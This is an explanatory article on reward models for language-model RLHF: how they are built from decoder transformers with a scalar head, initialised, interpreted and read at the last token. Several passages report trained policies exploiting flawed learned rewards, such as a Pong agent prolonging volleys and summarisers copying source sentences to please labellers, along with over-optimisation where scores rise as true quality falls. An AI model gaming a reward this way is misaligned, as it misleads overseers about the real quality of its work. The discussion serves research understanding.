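# Reward models for language models: how they are built, how the score is read at the last token, and how they train a policy

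## What a reward model is and what it stands in for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how highly people would rate the response. Developers use it to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, gets a score, and changes so that it tends to score higher. Unlike a video game, a condolence letter or news summary has no built-in score, and people cannot read and score the millions of attempts that a training run may involve. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a network to them, and use the network to score everything else.

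The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI said it had trained with this method. Today it is one part of post-training, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

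### States, actions and rewards

Lambert introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, and the *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. The *environment* is everything outside the thermostat. It determines the *transition* from one state to the next, with the room warming when the heater is on and cooling when it is off. It also returns a *reward*, which here is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

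At the start the policy is random and the temperature swings about. Over many runs, or *episodes*, the actions that led to reward become more probable, until the thermostat heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

maximise over π: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

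In a thermostat's environment, physics determines how fast the room warms up, but a person writes the reward function, and one line is enough. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from tasks for which nobody can write that line. It formally defines the problem as a decision process without a reward function. The process still has states, actions and transitions, but the user's intention exists only in their head.

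### Text generation as a decision process

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes them one at a time. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows how this fits the scheme above. The prompt is x and the response is y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Before the model writes token yₜ, the state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far. The action is yₜ. The policy is the language model itself, because it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The transition appends the chosen token to the text.

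| | Thermostat | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Room temperature | Prompt plus the tokens so far |
| Action | Heater on or off | The next token |
| Policy | Rule for switching the heater | The language model |
| Transition | The room warms or cools | The new token joins the text |
| Reward | 1 if within 2°F of the target, otherwise 0 | Nothing in the environment supplies one |

Generating text is easier than running the thermostat in that there is no physics to discover, since the same state and token always give the same next state. It is much harder in that there are far more actions and starting states. The thermostat had two actions, while the LLaMA models that Chaudhari and colleagues take as their example have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and so about 32,000 actions at every step. Any text a user might type is a possible starting state. A random policy would never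 make progress in a space this large. RLHF works only because the policy starts as a pretrained language model that already writes fluent text.

The reward model fills the gap in the last row of the table. For years, researchers tried to fill it with formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a translation or a summary with a reference text. These formulas take little compute but track quality poorly. For many requests there is no plausible formula. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a funny answer. People recognise one when they see it, but they cannot state the criteria. The remaining option is to learn a function r(x, y) from people's reactions.

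Chaudhari and colleagues treat the reward model as an approximation to an "oracular" reward, a function that would reproduce exactly the preferences behind people's feedback. The reward model is fitted on a tiny fraction of all possible prompts and responses, and nobody can query the oracular reward. After training, a developer can confirm that the policy's average score under the reward model has gone up, but this is evidence of a higher oracular reward only to the extent that the reward model is accurate on the responses the new policy writes. The oracular reward also may not exist, because a single number for each response averages over people who want different things, and the result may match no actual person's preferences.

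In practice developers simplify the decision process further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the training of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls its set-up a "bandit environment". The environment presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns one reward computed by the reward model, and ends the episode. The term comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine on which one pull of the lever has no effect on the next game. The whole response is treated as a single action. Lambert notes that, as a result, the response does not determine the next prompt, the reward applies to the response as a whole, and implementations usually set γ to 1, which removes discounting.

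The bandit view and the token-by-token view describe the same training. If every token gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets r(x, y), then with γ = 1 the rewards sum to r(x, y), the same as the single reward in the bandit view. (The KL penalty, a deduction for drifting away from the starting model, adds a small term at each token.) The bandit view makes clear how little information the policy gets. A response of three hundred tokens gets one score, which doesn't identify the sentence that spoiled it. Leike and colleagues call tracing an outcome back to the actions behind it *credit assignment*. They count it as an advantage of reward modelling that the learning algorithm does this, so the person giving feedback only has to judge the result.

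The bandit description fits a single question and answer best. When a conversation has several turns, or an agent runs a program and reads the output, there are real state transitions between actions, and developers can model the interaction as a longer episode.

### Inside the language model

A reward model is usually a language model with one part changed. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard language model design, the decoder-only transformer. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of blocks, which share the same structure but have their own learned weights, then processes these vectors. Each block has two parts. The first, self-attention, brings information from other positions into each position, and the model computes from the content how much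 to take from each. The second is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

A *causal mask* restricts self-attention in these models so that each position can use only itself and the positions before it. The model adds minus infinity to the attention score for every later position before the softmax, which makes that position's weight zero. The mask is needed because pretraining teaches the model to predict every next token of a text at once, and without the mask each prediction could use the token being predicted.

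The last block outputs one vector for each position, called the *hidden state*. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state of the third token carries information about only the first three tokens. The *output layer* multiplies a hidden state by a large matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The model draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

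For example, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 36 blocks, hidden states of 1,280 numbers each, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its output matrix therefore contains about 64 million numbers, which it uses to predict the next token. A reward model doesn't need to predict the next token and outputs only one number.

### Learned rewards, from simulated robots to text

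Learned rewards are older than large language models. Lambert begins the history with TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions as it acted and a reward model learned from the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network that may need thousands of hours of experience. Using a person directly as the reward function for that much experience would take too much of the person's time to be practical.

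"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) trained agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games without giving them the true reward. Three processes ran in parallel. The policy acted and learned to earn more of the reward predicted by a reward network. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. The reward network was trained on all the comparisons so far, using a ranking loss that pushes the preferred clip's score above the other's. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

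On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from an artificial labeller that always answered according to the true reward, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one, perhaps because it gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually led to success. The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the method matched or beat ordinary training on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In a demonstration with no built-in reward, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

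"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested what happens when all the human comparisons are gathered at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy optimised that part. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced very long volleys. The reward model had learned from early, clumsy play, so it had to score a kind of play that no one had judged.

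Leike and colleagues named the approach *reward modeling* and justified it as a way to separate learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. They assume, first, that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, much as networks learned to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. They also assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. If so, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. A bare yes-or-no answer is an exception they name, since it is about as hard to check as to produce, although asking for an explanation as well usually makes evaluation easier than production again. The second assumption seems more fragile for language models. Where people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, their comparisons will be wrong,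 and a reward model that fits those comparisons well will be wrong in the same way.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the method to pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and trained it on four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction in a positive tone, continuing it with vivid physical description, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts. Hired labellers saw four candidate texts and picked the best. Each policy trained on about two million episodes, but the style tasks needed only 5,000 human choices, or one for every 400 episodes, and the summarisation tasks used up to 60,000. Three years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied much the same method to general requests from users. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those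 of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### A test with a known reward

When a reward is learned from human preferences, researchers normally can't measure how much a policy loses by training on it, because they don't have the true reward for comparison. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human with a program. The program was a sentiment classifier, a six-layer transformer they trained on Amazon product reviews to tell positive from negative. Its log-odds for "positive" served as the true reward. The policy's task was to continue a 32- to 64-token excerpt from a novel with 24 more tokens, as positively as possible.

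The experiment compared two ways of training a 124-million-parameter policy. In the first, the policy trained directly on the classifier's score. In the second, the classifier served only as a mock labeller, picking the candidate continuation it scored highest. A separate reward model learned to reconstruct the score from these choices, and the policy trained on the reconstruction. Both versions aimed for a KL divergence of 8 nats from the starting model, because an unconstrained policy would have drifted into incoherent text. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds.

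With 20,000 to 60,000 queries to the mock labeller, the policy scored nearly as high on the classifier as a policy trained directly on the classifier's score. Early in training, the reward model sometimes sped up learning, as it had for Christiano and colleagues. Because the true reward was known, the trained policies could also be compared with the best possible policy at a given distance from the starting model. That policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the true reward and β sets the strength of the KL penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After two million episodes, the trained policies still fell well short of it. Longer training closed most of the gap, so the shortfall probably came more from too little policy training than from the quality of the reward.

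This is good evidence that choices between responses, without scores, carry enough information to rebuild a reward function that a policy can train on in place of the original. But the conditions were favourable. The original was itself a small transformer reading the same text, so another transformer could presumably imitate it easily. The mock labeller's choices were always consistent. The policy also stayed close to its starting point, where there is the least risk of over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls.

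People often disagree about which text is best. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports that when two of its authors labelled the same 100 queries for each of two tasks, they chose the same text out of four 62% of the time for sentiment and 61% for Reddit summaries. Guessing would give 25%. Pairs of hired labellers agreed 38% and 46% of the time, according to the appendix. (The main text gives these two figures as the agreement between authors and labellers, but the appendix gives 44% and 38% for that, so one of the two passages must be wrong.) Ouyang and colleagues report higher agreement for InstructGPT, 73% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77% in a separate group. But their reward model learns from pairs of responses, and if the agreement figures also refer to pairs, guessing would give 50%.

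Some of the disagreement is harmless. Ziegler and colleagues often asked people to choose between very similar texts from the same model, and a random choice between two equally good continuations gives the reward model no false information. Random error beyond that mostly seems to increase the number of labels needed. Christiano and colleagues measured this effect by running the same tasks with human and artificial labellers. On the robotics tasks, a human comparison was between half as useful and just as useful as an error-free one. On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of artificial labels.

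Another result from Ziegler and colleagues is harder to attribute to noise. Labellers compared the policy trained on 5,000 human choices with one trained on the review classifier, and preferred the first in 77% of cases. The classifier was the true reward in the mock experiment only because the researchers had defined it that way. It was a mediocre proxy for what people find positive and happy in fiction, and a reward model that reproduced it perfectly would have had the same fault.

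The summarisation tasks went wrong in a similar way, with real people supplying the labels. The policy trained on 60,000 labels learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and these made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences to check accuracy quickly. Averaging over more labellers would not have removed this error, because the labellers shared it.

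## Turning a language model into a reward model

The change to the network is small. A developer takes a trained decoder-only language model, removes the output layer that turns a hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and puts a linear layer with a single output in its place. Everything below that layer stays. The new network reads the prompt and response joined into one sequence, as ICLR Blogposts' *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes for OpenAI's early code. The new layer, called the *scalar head*, turns one hidden state h into the score:

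r(x, y) = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, and b is a single number, the bias. The dot means multiplying w and h entry by entry and adding up the products. The hidden state normally comes from the last token of the response.

Turning the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used into a reward model means replacing its output layer of 50,257 × 1,280 = 64,328,960 weights with a head of 1,280 weights and a bias. GPT-2 also uses the large matrix at the input to turn tokens into vectors, so the matrix stays in the network for that purpose. In the original output layer, each row of the matrix held 1,280 numbers for one token, and the dot product of that row with the hidden state h was the token's score. The scalar head does the same calculation with a single row. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives code for a standard reward model in which one line creates the head.

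The bias adds the same amount to every response's score, so it doesn't affect which of two responses scores higher. Comparisons therefore can't determine the bias, and developers set the zero point afterwards. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shifted its scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled theirs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on samples from the starting model.

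The summarisation team tested keeping the old output layer and using the probability that the language model gives to a response as its score. On pairs of summaries from policies already trained on human feedback, the log probability agreed with labellers at most 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. Using a larger language model didn't reliably help. The network has to learn quality from people's choices, so training on comparisons normally adjusts the blocks as well as the head.

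### The head's first weights

The blocks start with their pretrained weights, but the head starts from random numbers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives their distribution as N(0, 1/(d+1)), a normal distribution with mean 0, where d is the length of the hidden state. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced that work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and give N(0, 1/√(d+1)) instead. They call the original formula a minor typo because OpenAI's code doesn't match it.

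There is probably no typo. The second entry in N(·,·) is usually the variance in statistics, while programming libraries usually take the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A variance of 1/(d+1) means a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1). For GPT-2's 1,280 numbers, this is 1/√1,281, or about 0.028.

Copying the first formula into code as a standard deviation would make the weights about 36 times too small. The final normalisation step in a transformer leaves the entries of h with an average square of very roughly 1. The variance of w·h over random draws of w is then about 1,280 × 1/1,281, so the first scores are typically around 1 in size. With the mistaken value, they would be around 0.03. The blocks would also get a much weaker training signal at first, because a small change in h changes the score by w times that change, and everything the blocks learn from a comparison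 reaches them through w.

This may also explain why the random draw can matter even though the head is a tiny part of the network, since w sets the direction in which the blocks first move. The summarisation team found that both the head's initial weights and the order of the examples affected results, so they trained with between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the reward model that did best on validation data.

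### Which language model to start from

Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from the language model as it was before any reinforcement learning. When new labels came in during training, they went back to that original model, added a new random head, and trained on all the labels so far, rather than continuing from the previous reward model. They retrained this way 19 times after the first training. The summarisation team instead started from a supervised fine-tuned model, which had already learned to write summaries from human examples.

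The InstructGPT researchers built their final reward model from a less obvious starting point, a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly of questions and reasoning problems. They describe this choice as mostly a historical accident and report similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised fine-tuned model. They give no figures, so the comparison rules out a large difference at best. Another OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), found no benefit from first training the network on structured feedback about the coverage, coherence and accuracy of summaries.

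All these starting points were pretrained on a very large amount of text, and that pretraining seems to matter most because, as Ziegler and colleagues note, the reward model needs to understand language. Five thousand human choices can teach a pretrained network which continuations people find cheerful, but they are too few to teach a network English from scratch.

### What the reward model has to share with the policy

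The reward model usually has the same architecture and starting weights as the policy. The two networks are separate copies that start out almost identical, and their weights diverge as each is trained.

There are practical reasons for the reward model and the policy to share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The policy's output can then go straight into the reward model. Otherwise the developer has to convert the tokens back to text and split it again, since vocabularies differ a lot between model families (about 256,000 tokens for Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3). Developers also often use the trained reward model as the starting point for the value model, which predicts the reward still to come at each token. OpenAI did this for summarisation and InstructGPT. The value model has to make a prediction for every token the policy writes, which is awkward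 if it splits the text in different places.

*Llama 2* (2023) starts its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, changing only the head, so that they have the same information as the chat model. The paper argues that a mismatch in information could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations. Suppose a user asks who designed a bridge in a small town, and one response names the real engineer while another invents a name. A reward model with no information about the bridge can't tell which is right, so it may give both a high score for being specific and confident. The policy would then learn to invent names.

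The argument is plausible, but Meta's researchers don't report an experiment that tests it. If the policy learned the wrong engineer during pretraining, a reward model that starts from the same weights has probably inherited the error. InstructGPT is a partial counterexample, since a single 6-billion-parameter reward model scored policies of up to 175 billion parameters, which must have stored many facts that the reward model lacked. The resulting policies made up facts less often than GPT-3 did. But OpenAI's researchers measured this on tasks such as summarisation, where the facts are in the prompt and the reward model needs little outside knowledge, so the result doesn't settle what happens with the bridge.

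A reward model doesn't need the same architecture as the language model it trains. An encoder is a transformer without a causal mask, so each position can use the text after it as well as the text before it. Encoders are poorly suited to writing text one token at a time, but a reward model doesn't write text. Open Assistant, an open-source chatbot project, built a reward model on an encoder called DeBERTa V3 Large, and Meta's researchers compared it with their own. It agreed with human choices on 71.7% of OpenAI's summarisation pairs and 67.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, against 75.5% and 72.0% for Llama 2's helpfulness reward model. On Meta's own test sets it scored about 54%, barely above chance, while the two Llama 2 reward models scored between 56% and 65%. These results show that an encoder can learn a usable score, but not which architecture is better, because the models also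 differed in training data and Meta's had trained on comparisons like those in Meta's tests.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require the reward model to share weights with the policy, because the policy receives only the reward model's score. In their known-reward experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy directly on the output of a six-layer review classifier that shared none of the policy's weights.

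### Other heads

A developer who doubts that one linear layer is enough can put a small network on top of the hidden state:

r(x, y) = w₂·f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here f is a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With a middle layer as wide as GPT-2's hidden state, W₁ adds about 1.6 million weights. The benefit is uncertain when the whole network trains, because the 36 blocks can already learn to produce a hidden state that a linear head can use. A larger head should help more when the developer freezes the blocks.

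Some heads are even smaller than the standard one. Lambert describes the verifiers that OpenAI trained to judge solutions to school maths problems. They keep the language model's output layer and add a head with only two parameters, a multiplier and a bias applied to that layer's scores. Keeping the output layer made sense because the same network went on learning to predict the next token while it learned to judge solutions.

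Other designs produce several numbers. ArmoRM, an open reward model built on Llama 3, has 19 outputs for different qualities, and a gating network uses the prompt to set how much each one counts. The score is roughly the sum of gᵢ(x)(wᵢ·h), where gᵢ(x) is the weight for quality i and wᵢ·h is its output. Brevity can therefore count more on one prompt and thoroughness more on another, and a developer can check the separate outputs to see which quality lowered a score.

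Meta trained two separate reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict. On safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with people 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. Reinforcement learning used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

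### Reading the score as a direction

With a single linear head, the vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and apart from the bias, the score depends only on how far h extends along w. Moving h in any of the 1,279 independent directions perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library built around this fact for studying how reward models compute their scores.

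The library relies on another property of transformers. Each attention part and each small network in a block adds its output to a running vector, so the final vector is the sum of the token's embedding and all these additions. Multiplying a sum by w gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up:

r = w·h₀ + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

Here h₀ is the embedding, and aₗ and mₗ are what the attention and the small network in block l add. Each component contributes its own share of the score, though the split is exact only if the final normalisation is treated as a fixed rescaling. The same calculation can be done for an ordinary language model, but separately for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary.

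Nadaf applied this to ArmoRM and to Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model with a single scalar head, using about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In Skywork-Reward, the difference between the two responses' scores reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the blocks. In both models, the small network in the last block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 96% of pairs.

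A component's contribution to the score difference was a poor guide to its causal effect, so the large contributions from the last few blocks don't show that those blocks determine the score. Nadaf measured each component's effect by swapping its output between the preferred and the rejected response and recording how much the score changed. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one helpfulness pair, the last block's small network contributed 5.6 points to the score difference, but swapping its output had almost no effect, while swapping the first block's changed the score by 30. Everything later in the network builds on the first block, and other components can probably make up for a change near the end.

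The swapping test used only one pair for each of three qualities, so the correlations are rough, but the warning seems sound. The split shows where the final score builds up, which may not be where the network computes which answer is better.

Nadaf's results on concepts should also be read with caution. The directions extracted for "confidence" and "hedging" both pointed partly along Skywork-Reward's w, so moving the hidden state in either direction raised the score. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, which suggests that the directions also captured something else, perhaps general fluency. In a separate test with two pairs of texts, the same model gave the more confident versions lower scores.

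### Scoring every one-token answer

Another way to study a reward model is to score every possible single-token answer to a question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. This gives a complete ranking without anyone having to choose examples.

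Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma 2 put forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and the one built on Llama 3.2 put "freedom" first. At the bottom, the Gemma model had mostly slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model had mostly fragments of computer code. The low scores for code fragments may mean little, since a sensible policy wouldn't answer this question with one. More worryingly, the Llama model ranked "homosexuals" second-lowest of about 128,000 tokens. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear mostly in the rejected or unsafe examples of the training data, so the reward model learns to penalize the words themselves. They didn't trace the low score back to the data, but hate-speech detectors have made the same kind of error.

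The researchers also used one prompt asking for the best thing ever and another asking for the worst. If the scores measured only how well a word fits the question, words that scored high on one prompt should score low on the other. Many words scored low on both, and a few scored high on both, including non-committal ones such as "depends".

More common words also tended to score higher, in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Part of the reason is that positive words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst", so the evidence is weak for "best" and fairly strong for "worst". A reward model has much less reason than a language model to favour common words, so the preference is probably left over from pretraining.

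### Leanings inherited from the base model

Besides a bias toward common words, a reward model may inherit value biases from its base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this on the same ten models with 54 versions of the question. They used psychology word lists for *agency*, which covers individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, which covers relationships ("love", "friends"). On the positive questions, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The ten top-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama group.

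The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers also compared the language models by treating the difference between them as a reward. Rearranging the exp(r/β) formula for the best policy at a given distance from its starting model gives

r(x, y) = β log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

where π₁ is the starting model, π₂ is the trained one, and c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn the first into the second. The researchers weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, so that tokens neither model would ever write don't dominate. For the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama, the top token was "Freedom", and "Love" came second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark.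 "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they tried.

Developers of Llama-based reward models might still have simply used different data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed only during the first third of training. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data shrank the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons.

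These runs used low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer computing resources than full training but restricts how far each weight matrix can change. Full training might erase more of the base model's leaning. The training method seems to matter. Two reward models from another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but they keep the original output layer and train with an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to write, so they may retain more of its leanings. The "love" and "freedom" models from the earlier study come from the same series, so they are probably a more extreme example than a standard reward model.

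InstructGPT's finding that different starting points gave similar results is consistent with this. The paper compared versions of a single model family, and reward models can agree equally often with people's choices while differing on questions that the comparisons rarely cover. If the policy and the reward model start from the same base model, they share its leaning, and the KL penalty also keeps the policy close to where it began. Only the human comparisons can then counteract that leaning. A reward model from another family would also push the policy away from it, but towards a leaning of its own.

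## Reading the score at the last token

The last block of a decoder outputs one hidden state per position, but the scalar head takes a single vector. A prompt of 50 tokens and a response of 300 produce 350 hidden states. Choosing one of them or combining them into one vector is called *pooling*. Most reward models use only the hidden state at the last token, because the causal mask lets only that position attend to the whole sequence.

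### What each position can use

Suppose the prompt is "Capital of Australia?", the response is "Canberra." followed by an end token, and each word and punctuation mark is one token. Each row below is a position in this sequence, and the dots mark the tokens the model can use to compute the hidden state at that position.

| Position | Capital | of | Australia | ? | Canberra | . | End token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
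| 1. Capital | ● | | | | | | |
| 2. of | ● | ● | | | | | |
| 3. Australia | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| 4. ? | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| 5. Canberra | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| 6. . | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| 7. End token | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

If the response were "Sydney." instead, the token in the fifth column would change. Only the last three rows have a dot in that column, so only those three hidden states can differ between the right and wrong answers.

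At the first position, self-attention can take information only from that position. The softmax of a single attention score is always 1, so the attention output depends only on the token "Capital". The small network that follows uses only the vector at this position. At this position, the input to each later block is therefore the same for both responses.

A head that read the first position would give "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score, and training couldn't fix this. The ranking loss for a pair is

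−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the preferred response, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. If both scores come from the first position, their difference is 0 for every possible setting of the weights. The loss stays at log 2, about 0.69, and its gradient is zero. In a chat model that opens every conversation with the same marker, the head would give every conversation the same score. Reading the last prompt token would be little better, because that position can use the whole question but none of the answer.

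By contrast, encoders such as Google's BERT attach a special symbol to the beginning of the text, as Xiao and Zhu explain. Developers often train a classifier on that symbol's final vector, which serves as a summary of the text. This works because an encoder's first position can use every word that follows.

*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tried the same arrangement in a decoder, Llama-3.2-3B, by putting a learnable summary token in front of the input. The classifier did barely better than chance on a dataset with five classes and collapsed on one with fourteen. Because of the mask, it received the same vector for every text and could only give the same answer each time. Reading the last token instead gave F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.853 and 0.866.

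A developer can also remove a decoder's mask so that each position can use later ones. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes both approaches among embedding models, which turn a text into one vector, often for search. LLM2Vec and NV-Embed start from decoders and remove the mask, while Qwen3 Embedding keeps it and reads the last token. The decoder's blocks were trained with the mask in place, so LLM2Vec has to adapt the model to its removal before averaging the hidden states works well.

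### Whether the last token has to be an end token

Developers commonly add a fixed end token after the response and read the score there, but they do this for practical reasons. The causal mask requires only that the score be read at a position with no content after it. The response's own last word or full stop would also work, because each position can use its own token.

One reason to read the score at an end token is that the input at that position is always the same, so differences between hidden states come from the text before it. The last text token varies, since one response may end in a full stop and another in the closing bracket of a program. Because the network was pretrained to predict the next token, its hidden state at a word carries a lot of information about that word and what is likely to follow it. A head that reads the last text token has to separate this information from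 the quality of the response.

The symbol also indicates that the response is finished. "Take two tablets" could be a complete answer or the start of "Take two tablets only if your doctor agrees". Without an end token, the network receives the same input in both cases and has to give the same score. With one, it can learn to score an answer lower for stopping too early. (Responses that reach a length limit and never produce an end token need separate treatment when the developer prepares the input.)

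*Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tests four pooling methods in reward models that were otherwise the same, trained from LLaMA-7B on about 91,000 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. The first method reads the last text token, and the second reads an end token placed directly after it. The third averages all the hidden states, and the fourth, called max pooling, takes the largest value of each entry over all positions. The last text token gave the highest test accuracy throughout training. The end token was clearly behind it, and max pooling was worst. The paper shows these results as learning curves without final figures, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

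Cheng and colleagues suspect that reading the score at the end token worked less well because LLaMA's pretraining had not included one, and fewer than 200,000 comparisons were not enough for the model to learn it. This is plausible. The end token's vector determines how much information its position takes from each earlier position, so if the vector is close to random, the position collects information from the response more or less arbitrarily. Training had to correct this in a single pass of roughly 1,400 updates, with a learning rate of one millionth. The last text token, by contrast, was usually a full stop or a common word, which the network had already processed many times. But Cheng and colleagues didn't test their explanation by training the end token first and repeating the comparison.

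The poor result for max pooling is less surprising, because it can take the first entry from one position and the second from another, so the combined vector may be unlike any hidden state the network has produced. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) looked for directions in the hidden states of three instruction-tuned models that separate true from false answers and positive from negative reviews. Max pooling also separated them less well than the last token in every case.

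Huang and colleagues avoided the problem of an unfamiliar end token by using the same one throughout. They used the end-of-text marker already in their base model's vocabulary, which typically separates documents in pretraining data. They put it after each of the 116,722 human summaries used for supervised fine-tuning, and after every summary in the 92,858 comparisons used to train the reward model. Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model when to write the marker. It has less effect on the hidden state at the marker itself, because no text follows for the model to predict. That hidden state's usefulness to the head therefore probably comes from pretraining and the comparisons.

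The pipeline works well with a familiar end token, but Huang and colleagues didn't compare that token with the last text token. They suspect that the choice of special token doesn't matter as long as the response ends with one. They also cite a talk in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that OpenAI's newer GPT systems read the score at a token reserved for the reward.

### Scores at earlier positions

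A developer can apply the head at every position, and the result looks like a running score. Huang and colleagues did this for a summary written by a 1-billion-parameter policy and scored by a reward model of the same size. They show the beginning and end of the summary:

| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| Be | −4.87 |
| en | −4.47 |
| with | −5.85 |
| GF | −4.99 |
| for | −7.04 |
| 15 | −6.57 |
| … | … |
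| leave | −4.63 |
| me | −3.93 |
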